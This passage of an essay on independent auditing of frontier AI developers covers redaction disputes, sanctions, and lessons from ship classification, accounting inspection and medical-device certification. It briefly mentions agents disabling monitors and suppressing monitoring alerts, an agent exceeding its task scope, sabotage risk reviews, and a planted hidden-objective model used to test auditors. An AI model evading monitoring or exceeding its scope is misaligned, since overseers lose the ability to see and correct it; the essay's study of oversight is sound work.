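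A developer's feedback can improve a report, because its engineers may notice that a tester used an outdated model or misread a log, but it can also soften the report even if the developer has no veto. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

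Findings often reach a company's staff long before the public. In 2025, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could make its gpt-oss-120b model dangerous through further training. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations early enough to affect the model's release. These went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises the company's leaders. METR's public account needed OpenAI's approval and appeared in October, 11 weeks after OpenAI had released the model for anyone to download.

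Few rules require anyone to report a bad audit finding to a public authority. California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but an auditor can find a serious weakness before it causes any incident. A 2016 federal law protects individuals who confidentially reveal a trade secret to officials to report a suspected legal violation, so it would not protect an evaluator who reported a dangerous but legal weakness.

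### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, the companies had wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

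The companies worried that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and not letting an evaluator work inside two developers at once. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but information about a model's risks may itself be confidential.

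Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The companies' replies are partly compatible with the original account, because a company can ask for a lot at first and settle for less.

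METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the same week as the Reuters report. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV. Prompt publication matters because a developer can reduce a finding's effect by delaying it until after a release. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that limits redactions to areas such as customer data and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

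OpenAI's November terms for Apollo Research are also better than those of its summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

Evaluators have tried to set common terms so that they do not have to negotiate them in each contract. The voluntary standard AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR staff helped write it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In an open letter of September 2026, which had more than 200 signatories by mid-October, evaluators also called for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

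Common terms make it harder for a developer to win concessions from one evaluator by threatening to hire another. If every respected evaluator insists on disclosing redactions, a developer that refuses has to hire an unknown evaluator or go without. But evaluators cannot force a developer to accept these terms, and an evaluator that badly wants access may agree to weaker ones. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

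### Redaction, editorial control and a referee

Redacting details that would help an attacker or a competitor is different from editorial control, which changes what readers learn about the developer. Suppose an auditor writes that agents disabled a monitor by changing a particular setting, hiding 300 actions over two weeks. The developer could reasonably remove the setting's name until it had fixed the fault. But replacing the rest of the sentence with "the review identified opportunities to strengthen monitoring" would hide the finding.

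The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what risk they are testing for and what kind of user the test represents. UK AISI, the British government institute, summarises the Canadian approach as being open about intent and method while using "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as biological test data or working jailbreaks. Readers can then judge whether the test suited its purpose without being able to repeat the dangerous part.

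Evaluators can also describe a redaction without revealing what it covers. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that it had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions. METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted text and published its opinion of the redactions, including whether their scope and the stated reasons were acceptable.

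That works if the evaluator has seen everything and feels free to object. An independent referee would be useful when the two sides disagree. A column in Financial Express proposes that a reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold from the public version, while the report still records the conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any important disagreement. Similarly, when a government agency refuses to release a record, American judges can read it in private and decide whether the agency's reason is sound.

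A referee would need a deadline, perhaps ten working days, or the procedure would become another way to delay publication. The referee might also be too cautious, because people would blame it for a leak but rarely hear about an unnecessary redaction. It could reduce this bias by publishing how often it sided with each party. A government institute has the clearances to serve as referee, but developers may distrust it if the same government could later sue them. Evaluators and developers may find it easier to accept a small panel that they appoint jointly.

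### What could make a developer act

Even a complete public report may change nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Still, she and her colleagues write that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more varied expertise.

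Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) adds two warnings from a paper Bogen co-wrote in September. Companies may capture the scheme and use it as a "regulatory moat" against competitors. Industry proposals also concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, so a company could fix everything its auditor found and still treat people unfairly. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had similarly argued in a comment to the US government, quoted in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, that voluntary measures are insufficient because oversight must affect what developers care about most.

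There is also a reasonable case for voluntary action. Developers can fix a fault within days, whereas a court may take years. They are also likely to show an auditor more if the auditor cannot punish them. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, ITPro reported, and no regulator had ordered the company to withhold it. But OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, during a period of intense public pressure, so this is weak evidence of what a developer would do about an outsider's finding when there is less pressure.

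Damage to a company's reputation is the easiest sanction to impose, but it depends on findings being published and customers being able to compare companies. A board can act without waiting for the public. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that safety and security decisions are the one area where OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control after the company's restructuring, so the nonprofit must answer for the Hugging Face attack. A board with this much control could hold back a model or replace the managers responsible. It might also hesitate, because acting would mean admitting that it had supervised the company badly.

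The threat of losing insurance or customers can be more persuasive, as nuclear utilities know from their mutual insurer. No AI insurer has comparable influence yet. Large customers, including governments, could require a valid audit in their contracts for AI services, but a customer who depends on a model may be reluctant to give it up.

Fines vary enormously with how a court counts violations. California's suit against OpenAI asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents once each, the two named defendants together would pay

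80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court can also count misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

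Political pressure can weaken sanctions after a bad finding. Half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026 went to deals linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California still sued OpenAI, but not until four months after the attack.

The most direct sanction is for a government to block a release. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Blocking a release can prevent harm that a fine would only punish afterwards. It also does the most damage if the auditor is wrong, and it does little about a model that the developer uses only internally. A regulator would therefore do better to order the developer to fix the fault by a set date, and to block the release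 only if the developer misses that date or the danger is immediate.

### How a ship loses its class

Shipping has long used a system like this, run mostly by private inspectors. Classification societies set technical rules for ships, inspect them during construction and service, and issue a certificate of class to those that comply. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, began in the eighteenth century, when marine insurers in London wanted to know which ships were sound. Shipowners now choose and pay their society. Many governments also authorize these societies to carry out the safety inspections that international treaties require.

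A surveyor who finds a badly corroded bulkhead, for example, can impose a "condition of class", which gives the owner a deadline for the repair. A surveyor then checks the work. If the owner misses the deadline, the classification society can suspend the ship's class, and it normally withdraws class if the suspension lasts six months. At the leading societies, suspension is automatic when the main five-yearly survey is overdue.

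A ship classification society cannot fine the owner or arrest the ship, but insurers and port authorities act on its decision. Under common hull insurance terms, cover ends when a ship's class lapses, although a ship at sea usually stays insured until it reaches port. Liability insurers also require a ship to be in class, and port authorities can detain a ship that lacks valid safety certificates. The owner therefore has a strong reason to pay for the repairs needed to keep the ship in class.

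The system failed with the *Erika*, a Maltese-registered tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was certified by the Italian classification society RINA, whose surveyor had examined it the month before, noted corrosion, and put off closer measurements until January. French courts convicted RINA of negligence, along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

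The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. It had passed an annual survey by the American Bureau of Shipping six months earlier. Spain sued the bureau in New York and lost in 2012, because the appeals court found too little evidence that the bureau had been reckless. The ship had valid certificates, which were evidence that somebody had inspected it but a poor guarantee that it was sound.

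The sinkings also drew attention to "class hopping", in which an owner who faces an expensive repair moves the ship to a more lenient society. The *Erika* had moved from Bureau Veritas to RINA in 1998, though this does not prove its owner was avoiding repairs. The leading societies already had an agreement on transfers and tightened it after the accident. The old society must pass on its records, and the owner must complete overdue surveys and repairs before the new society issues a full certificate. The European Union wrote similar requirements into law in 2001.

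Tanker spills of more than 700 tonnes then fell from almost eight a year in the 1990s to about three in the 2000s and fewer than two in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the tanker industry's advisory body on spills. The transfer rules account for only part of the decline, because governments also phased out single-hulled tankers and European ports began to ban ships that inspectors had repeatedly detained.

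AI auditors could copy the transfer rule without waiting for a law. A developer that changed auditors would have to let the old auditor give the new one a list of unresolved findings, and the new auditor would not issue a clean report until the developer had dealt with them. Finding anyone to take the ports' role would be harder. Cloud companies could refuse to host a model without a valid audit, but several of them own stakes in the developers whose models they would be refusing.

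### Should a passed audit protect the developer?

If a bad finding can bring penalties, developers may ask for a benefit when the finding is good. The original text of California's SB 813 offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but the enacted law appears to leave this out.

Supporters of a liability shield argue that it would give developers a reason to accept a demanding audit and let them know in advance what the law requires. But a developer that had passed would have less reason to take further precautions. For example, a hypothetical developer could spend $6 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. Under full liability, the safeguard would save the developer $10 million on average, so it would be worth buying. If passing an audit defeated half of all claims, the safeguard would save only $5 million, and the developer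 would have no financial reason to buy it. A complete shield would reduce the saving to nothing and leave victims to bear the loss.

In American law, a medical device manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends on how thoroughly the device was reviewed. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that has passed the FDA's most rigorous review. In 1996 it had refused such broad protection for a device that the agency had cleared by a quicker route because it was similar to an existing product. Most current AI audits are much closer to the quicker route, and private evaluators lack the FDA's public authority.

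Shipping protects owners differently, by limiting their liability. Under the treaties that applied to the *Erika* spill, a tanker owner had to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, but normally only up to a limit, which was about €13 million for that ship. A fund financed by oil importers raised the total available to about €185 million. The owner got the limit in exchange for strict liability and compulsory insurance, not for passing a survey. Claims after the *Prestige* spill far exceeded the money available, so many victims were not fully compensated.

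A narrower protection might suit AI better. The Associated Press notes that California's complaint relies partly on problems that OpenAI had itself reported, including agents that suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to write such problems down. American law addresses a similar problem in aviation. People who sue for damages over an accident can use the facts collected by the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators as evidence, but not the Board's conclusions. Under a comparable rule for AI audits, an injured person could still prove what the developer did, and the developer would have less reason to fight over the auditor's wording.

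## Who checks the auditors

With an outside audit, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and the auditor's work is about as hard to see. The auditor may be careless, lack expertise or be too friendly with its client, and someone reading a clean report has no way to tell. Mistakes in the audit will carry over into any penalty, insurance premium or legal protection that depends on it.

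### Ways to check an auditor

A higher body can accredit an auditor before it starts work by studying its methods and staff and sometimes watching it carry out a test. An accredited auditor has shown that it can do good work, but it may still do bad work for a particular client. To detect that, somebody has to inspect completed audits or send a second team to repeat them.

Inspectors usually read the auditor's working papers, which is fairly cheap if the auditor kept them to a standard such as the PCAOB's AS 1215. But the papers can describe a test that nobody did. A second team can discover this by repeating the test, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the pollution measurements. Repeating a whole audit roughly doubles its cost, so second teams normally repeat only a sample of the work.

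Rotation limits how long an auditor stays with a client. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must hand over after five years, although the firm may stay. The new partner has less reason to defend past audit decisions.

Cooling-off periods restrict moves between auditors and the companies they audit. An American accounting firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. Inspectors can also move to the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, people who had left the PCAOB for KPMG, or hoped to, gave the firm confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff went back over those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal training tests.

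Liability makes a negligent auditor compensate the people it harmed. It lets victims challenge an audit that inspectors missed, but it works slowly, and only if the auditor has money. A nonprofit with a budget of $10 million could not pay for a $1 billion accident, and the cost of defending a lawsuit might force it to close even if it had done nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose narrow legal protection for good-faith audits, only for auditors that follow established best practice.

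### When accountants review each other

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a public body, inspects the audits of listed companies. For work outside the PCAOB's inspections, such as audits of private companies and pension plans, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's national association, runs a peer review programme in which firms review one another.

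| | AICPA peer review | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Usually another accounting firm, which the reviewed firm chooses and pays | The board's own employees |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years for smaller ones |
| How it picks files | The reviewer picks a cross-section weighted towards risk, and must include certain types of work, such as pension plan audits | Mostly by risk, with some at random |
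| What it publishes | Often nothing about a named firm, unless the firm agrees or a state requires it | A report on each inspection, without the clients' names |
| What it can impose | Training, outside checks on future work, and removal from the programme, which can cost a firm its state licence | Fines, bans on individuals, and loss of the right to audit listed companies |

A peer reviewer grades the whole firm. According to the AICPA, a "pass" means that the firm's quality controls give reasonable assurance that its work meets professional standards in all material respects. A "pass with deficiencies" means the same except for the faults described, and a firm with more serious faults fails. Few firms fail. In 2025, the Virginia Society of CPAs accepted 61 reviews of firms' quality controls. Of those firms, 56 passed, four passed with deficiencies and one failed.

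These grades may reflect good work, lenient reviewers or both. In 2015 the US Department of Labor tested this by examining a statistical sample of 400 pension and benefit plan audits. It found major deficiencies in 39 per cent, and concluded that peer review had done little to identify bad audits. The AICPA has since tightened the programme.

Before 2002, the largest accounting firms reviewed each other's audits of listed companies, and none had ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. The firms had reason to go easy on each other because each would be reviewed in turn, and a handful of AI developers would have the same reason. Congress then took inspection of these audits away from the profession and gave it to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board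 (PCAOB).

States can also check the reviewers. In California, a committee monitors peer review. Its annual reports, published by the California Department of Consumer Affairs, include pass and fail figures and the results of oversight visits to the bodies that run the programme.

### What PCAOB inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors examine selected parts of an audit, usually where they expect problems. The most serious findings, in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, go into Part I.A of the public report on the firm. The client's accounts may still have been correct.

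The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them if the firm has not fixed the faults by then. In September 2026 it added such criticisms to two older reports (PCAOB, 2026).

In 2025 the board inspected parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that 23 per cent had at least one Part I.A deficiency, down from 38 per cent in 2024.

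| Group of audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors look for risky audits, so the 23 per cent is not an estimate for all listed companies. The rate can change if the board picks different files or treats borderline faults more leniently, even if auditors work as before.

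CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC may have removed findings from the Big Four's inspection reports after the firms objected. The firms' earlier trend would have led to a rate of inspection findings of 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, about twice the reported figure. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent and then 5 per cent. The post calculates odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone produced the four firms' latest improvement. It also notes that the PCAOB dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating them all on the same day a year earlier. The objection process is confidential, and the post describes its explanation as speculative.

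Special treatment for the Big Four cannot fully explain the drop, because the rate at some smaller American firms fell even further. More lenient inspections across all firms could explain it, as could better audits. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant problems in 23 per cent of the files it inspected in 2025, almost the same as the year before. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that findings at listed companies worldwide rose slightly. The sudden improvement therefore seems to be mainly American, which makes a change in American inspections more plausible but does not prove it.

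### Does inspection improve audits?

Studies that do not rely on the board's own deficiency rates give better evidence. Some governments, including China's at the time, kept the board's inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) 
compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not, all of them auditing American-listed companies. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

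In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after the board began inspecting its auditor, apparently because investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised trial, but together they make a good case that inspection helps.

Audit clients also use inspection results. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 chairs of company audit committees in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that they compare inspection reports when judging their auditor. An AI developer's board could do the same if somebody published similar reports on AI auditors.

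### The PCAOB under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July. The SEC, which appoints the members, has since replaced all but one of them, and Demetrios Logothetis became chair in February 2026.

The SEC also approves the board's budget. It cut the budget by 9.4 per cent for 2026, to $362.1 million, and reduced the board chair's pay by 52 per cent (SEC, 2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that the levy that funds the budget acts as a tax on companies, and that controlling it is a crucial check on the board's power over audit firms. The 2027 budget is smaller again, at $350 million, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

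Enforcement has fallen much further than the budget. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 cases over audits before Williams left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026). The first 28 accounted for more than 98 per cent of that year's $17.6 million in penalties. The SEC is now setting up its own enforcement team for auditors, according to Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*. This could make up for some of the decline, but The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports that the SEC opened only two cases against auditors in 2025.

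Logothetis also plans to change the inspections. In a consultation described in Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026), the board asks whether inspectors should concentrate more on a firm's quality controls. Good controls can prevent faults in hundreds of audits at once, but an inspector who spends less time on completed audits is less likely to notice when a firm doesn't follow its controls. According to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026), the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which represents the people who rely on audits.

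The levy does not protect the PCAOB from the government, which approves its spending. An inspectorate for AI auditors would have the same weakness. The PCAOB's best protection may be the law that makes it publish a report on every inspection of a listed company's auditor. Without those reports, outsiders could not have questioned the sudden improvement.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. In the European Union, government agencies do not approve most medical devices themselves. The manufacturer hires a notified body, usually a private company that a government has designated for the work. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company.

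TÜV had to examine the design file for the implants, approve PIP's quality system, and visit from time to time to check that PIP followed it. The file described implants filled with an approved medical silicone. From about 2001, PIP filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone instead.

TÜV made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Lawyers for a German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

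The patient's case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But the Court also held that a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. It left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. The patient then lost in Germany because she had not shown that TÜV had such evidence at the time.

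A French court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud was discovered, the Paris appeals court found that TÜV had been negligent. The threat of liability may make auditors more careful in general, but these rulings came far too late to protect PIP's patients.

The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires much of what TÜV had not done. A notified body must audit a manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, it must also test samples or check how the manufacturer made them. A lead auditor should not normally work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

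The regulation also tightened control of the notified bodies. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now join the national authority when it assesses a candidate body, so a lenient government cannot easily approve a weak candidate. The national authority must monitor each body at least once a year and review a sample of its assessments.

Stricter control reduced the EU's capacity to certify medical devices. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified when the new rules took effect, well below the number under the old ones. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because there were too few bodies to certify them in time. A government that sets a high standard for AI auditors should expect similar delays, and would do better to start accrediting auditors well before audits become compulsory.

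An AI auditor could repeat TÜV's mistake by checking a developer's written procedures on dates agreed in advance. To avoid this, it would need the right to pick its own samples and to compare the developer's claims with records kept for another purpose, such as chip invoices.

### What AVERI does

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to campaign for independent audits of frontier developers. The nonprofit also publishes research on how to conduct them, including *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI cannot license auditors, discipline them, or demand access to a developer, and it is not among the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have announced.

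When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI products and so may gain business if audits become common. These interests are a reason for AVERI to remain separate from any body that decides which auditors may work, though they do not make its research wrong.

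Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so an auditor could qualify to test a model's hacking skills without expertise in biological weapons. Until this system exists, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good the audits are.

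### Standards that could serve

International standards already set out how to judge testers and inspectors in other industries, and some would transfer to AI.

| Standard | Written for | Possible use in AI | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Repeatable tests, such as refusal rates | Whether the test measures the right danger |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Visits to data centres and checks of safeguards | How much an inspector must know about AI |
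| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify a company's management of AI | Audits of a developer's internal rules and controls | Whether a particular model is dangerous |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | The accreditation bodies themselves | Control of whoever accredits AI auditors | Where that body would find AI experts |

ISO/IEC 17025 is probably the best starting point for evaluations, because it requires laboratories to validate their methods and, where possible, compare their results with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the most specific to AI, but it concerns management systems, so an auditor could meet it without being able to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

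Accountants are also moving into the field. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a scheme in which the AICPA and AIUC combine an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai points out that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from strict accreditation rules, but this point is hard to dispute. California's coming register of AI auditors will not test their skill.

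### Who can judge an AI auditor's skill

An assessor who knows less than the auditor can check that the paperwork is complete but may not notice that a test was badly designed. Most people who know enough to notice have worked for a developer, work for an auditor or might soon apply to one. Because the field is small, assessors will probably also know the people they assess.

One solution is to test auditors on planted faults. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not.

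An accreditation body could give every applicant a model with a planted fault. The assessors would only need to know what the fault was, so they would not have to be better auditors than the applicants. Somebody would have to build new models regularly, because auditors would soon hear about the old ones. The government institutes in Britain and the United States are good candidates to build them, since they do not depend on audit fees. However, a planted fault can be easier to find than a natural one, and an auditor that passes may still be too timid to report what it finds at a client.

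Embedded evaluators are at particular risk of becoming timid. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks, and that friendship then makes criticism difficult. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating evaluators would help, but it takes more people.

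### Are there enough auditors?

Nobody appears to have reliably counted qualified AI auditors, but the evidence suggests a serious shortage. Even METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot properly audit a role that none of its members understands. A single audit might therefore need specialists in training data, chips, computer security and biology.

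Suppose that each of the six companies in the White House accord had six embedded evaluators all year. (The team size matches METR's at Anthropic, but the rest of the example is invented.) This would take 36 people. If every evaluator then had to spend one year away from developers after three years inside them, a quarter of the workforce would always be unavailable, and the scheme would need

36 ÷ 0.75 = 48 people,

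about as many as METR's entire staff. This does not include anyone to inspect their work, test models from outside or examine smaller developers.

Longer assignments would reduce the number of auditors needed but increase the risk of capture. Accountants could take over some of the work, freeing the scarce specialists to study models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has all the skills. Training more people would help most, but developers can usually pay them more than a nonprofit can.

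### Does the checking ever end?

One objection to outside auditing is that the checking never ends. If the public cannot trust a developer without an auditor, it may not trust the auditor without an inspector, or that inspector without another. Each new layer would then add cost and still leave the last inspector unchecked.

The cost is the easier part to answer, because each layer needs to check only a sample of the one below. If every layer costs 5 per cent as much as the one it checks, the total for an endless chain is

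1 + 0.05 + 0.05<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.053

times the cost of the audits alone. In practice, each layer also needs an office and a few experts however little it inspects, which makes long chains impractical in a small industry.

A sample can also deter bad work that it does not catch. Suppose that an auditor would gain $3 million from a lenient report and lose $40 million in future profits if it lost its accreditation. If a re-check exposes half of all lenient reports, leniency stops paying once inspectors re-check at least

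$3 million ÷ (0.5 × $40 million) = 15 per cent

of audits. (These numbers are invented too.) The auditor must not know which audits the inspectors will choose, which is why the leak to KPMG was so damaging. The penalty must also be believable, which is difficult when there are few qualified auditors.

Sampling is less reassuring when there are few audits and each one matters a lot. Six developers audited twice a year would have 12 audits between them, and a 15 per cent sample would be about two. If one of the 12 was badly wrong, inspectors who picked two at random would miss it five times out of six. They would do better to repeat one or two important tests from every audit, choosing them after the auditor had finished.

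Extra layers of checking also help much less if they tend to miss the same faults. If an auditor misses 30 per cent of serious faults and an inspector then misses 30 per cent of those, 9 per cent get through. If both used the same flawed test, the figure could stay close to 30 per cent. An inspector should therefore use different methods from the auditor where possible and, ideally, come from a different profession.

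The chain can work without a perfect inspector at the top if people outside it can see when it fails. Ruptured breast implants exposed fraud by the manufacturer PIP after its notified body had missed it for years, and bankruptcies have exposed bad financial audits. Waiting for such evidence is dangerous in AI, because the first clear sign of a bad audit could be a catastrophe. Smaller incidents are more useful evidence. Developers already have to report critical safety incidents to California, and officials could compare each report with the developer's most recent audit. If the auditor had approved the safeguard that failed, officials should inspect its working papers next.
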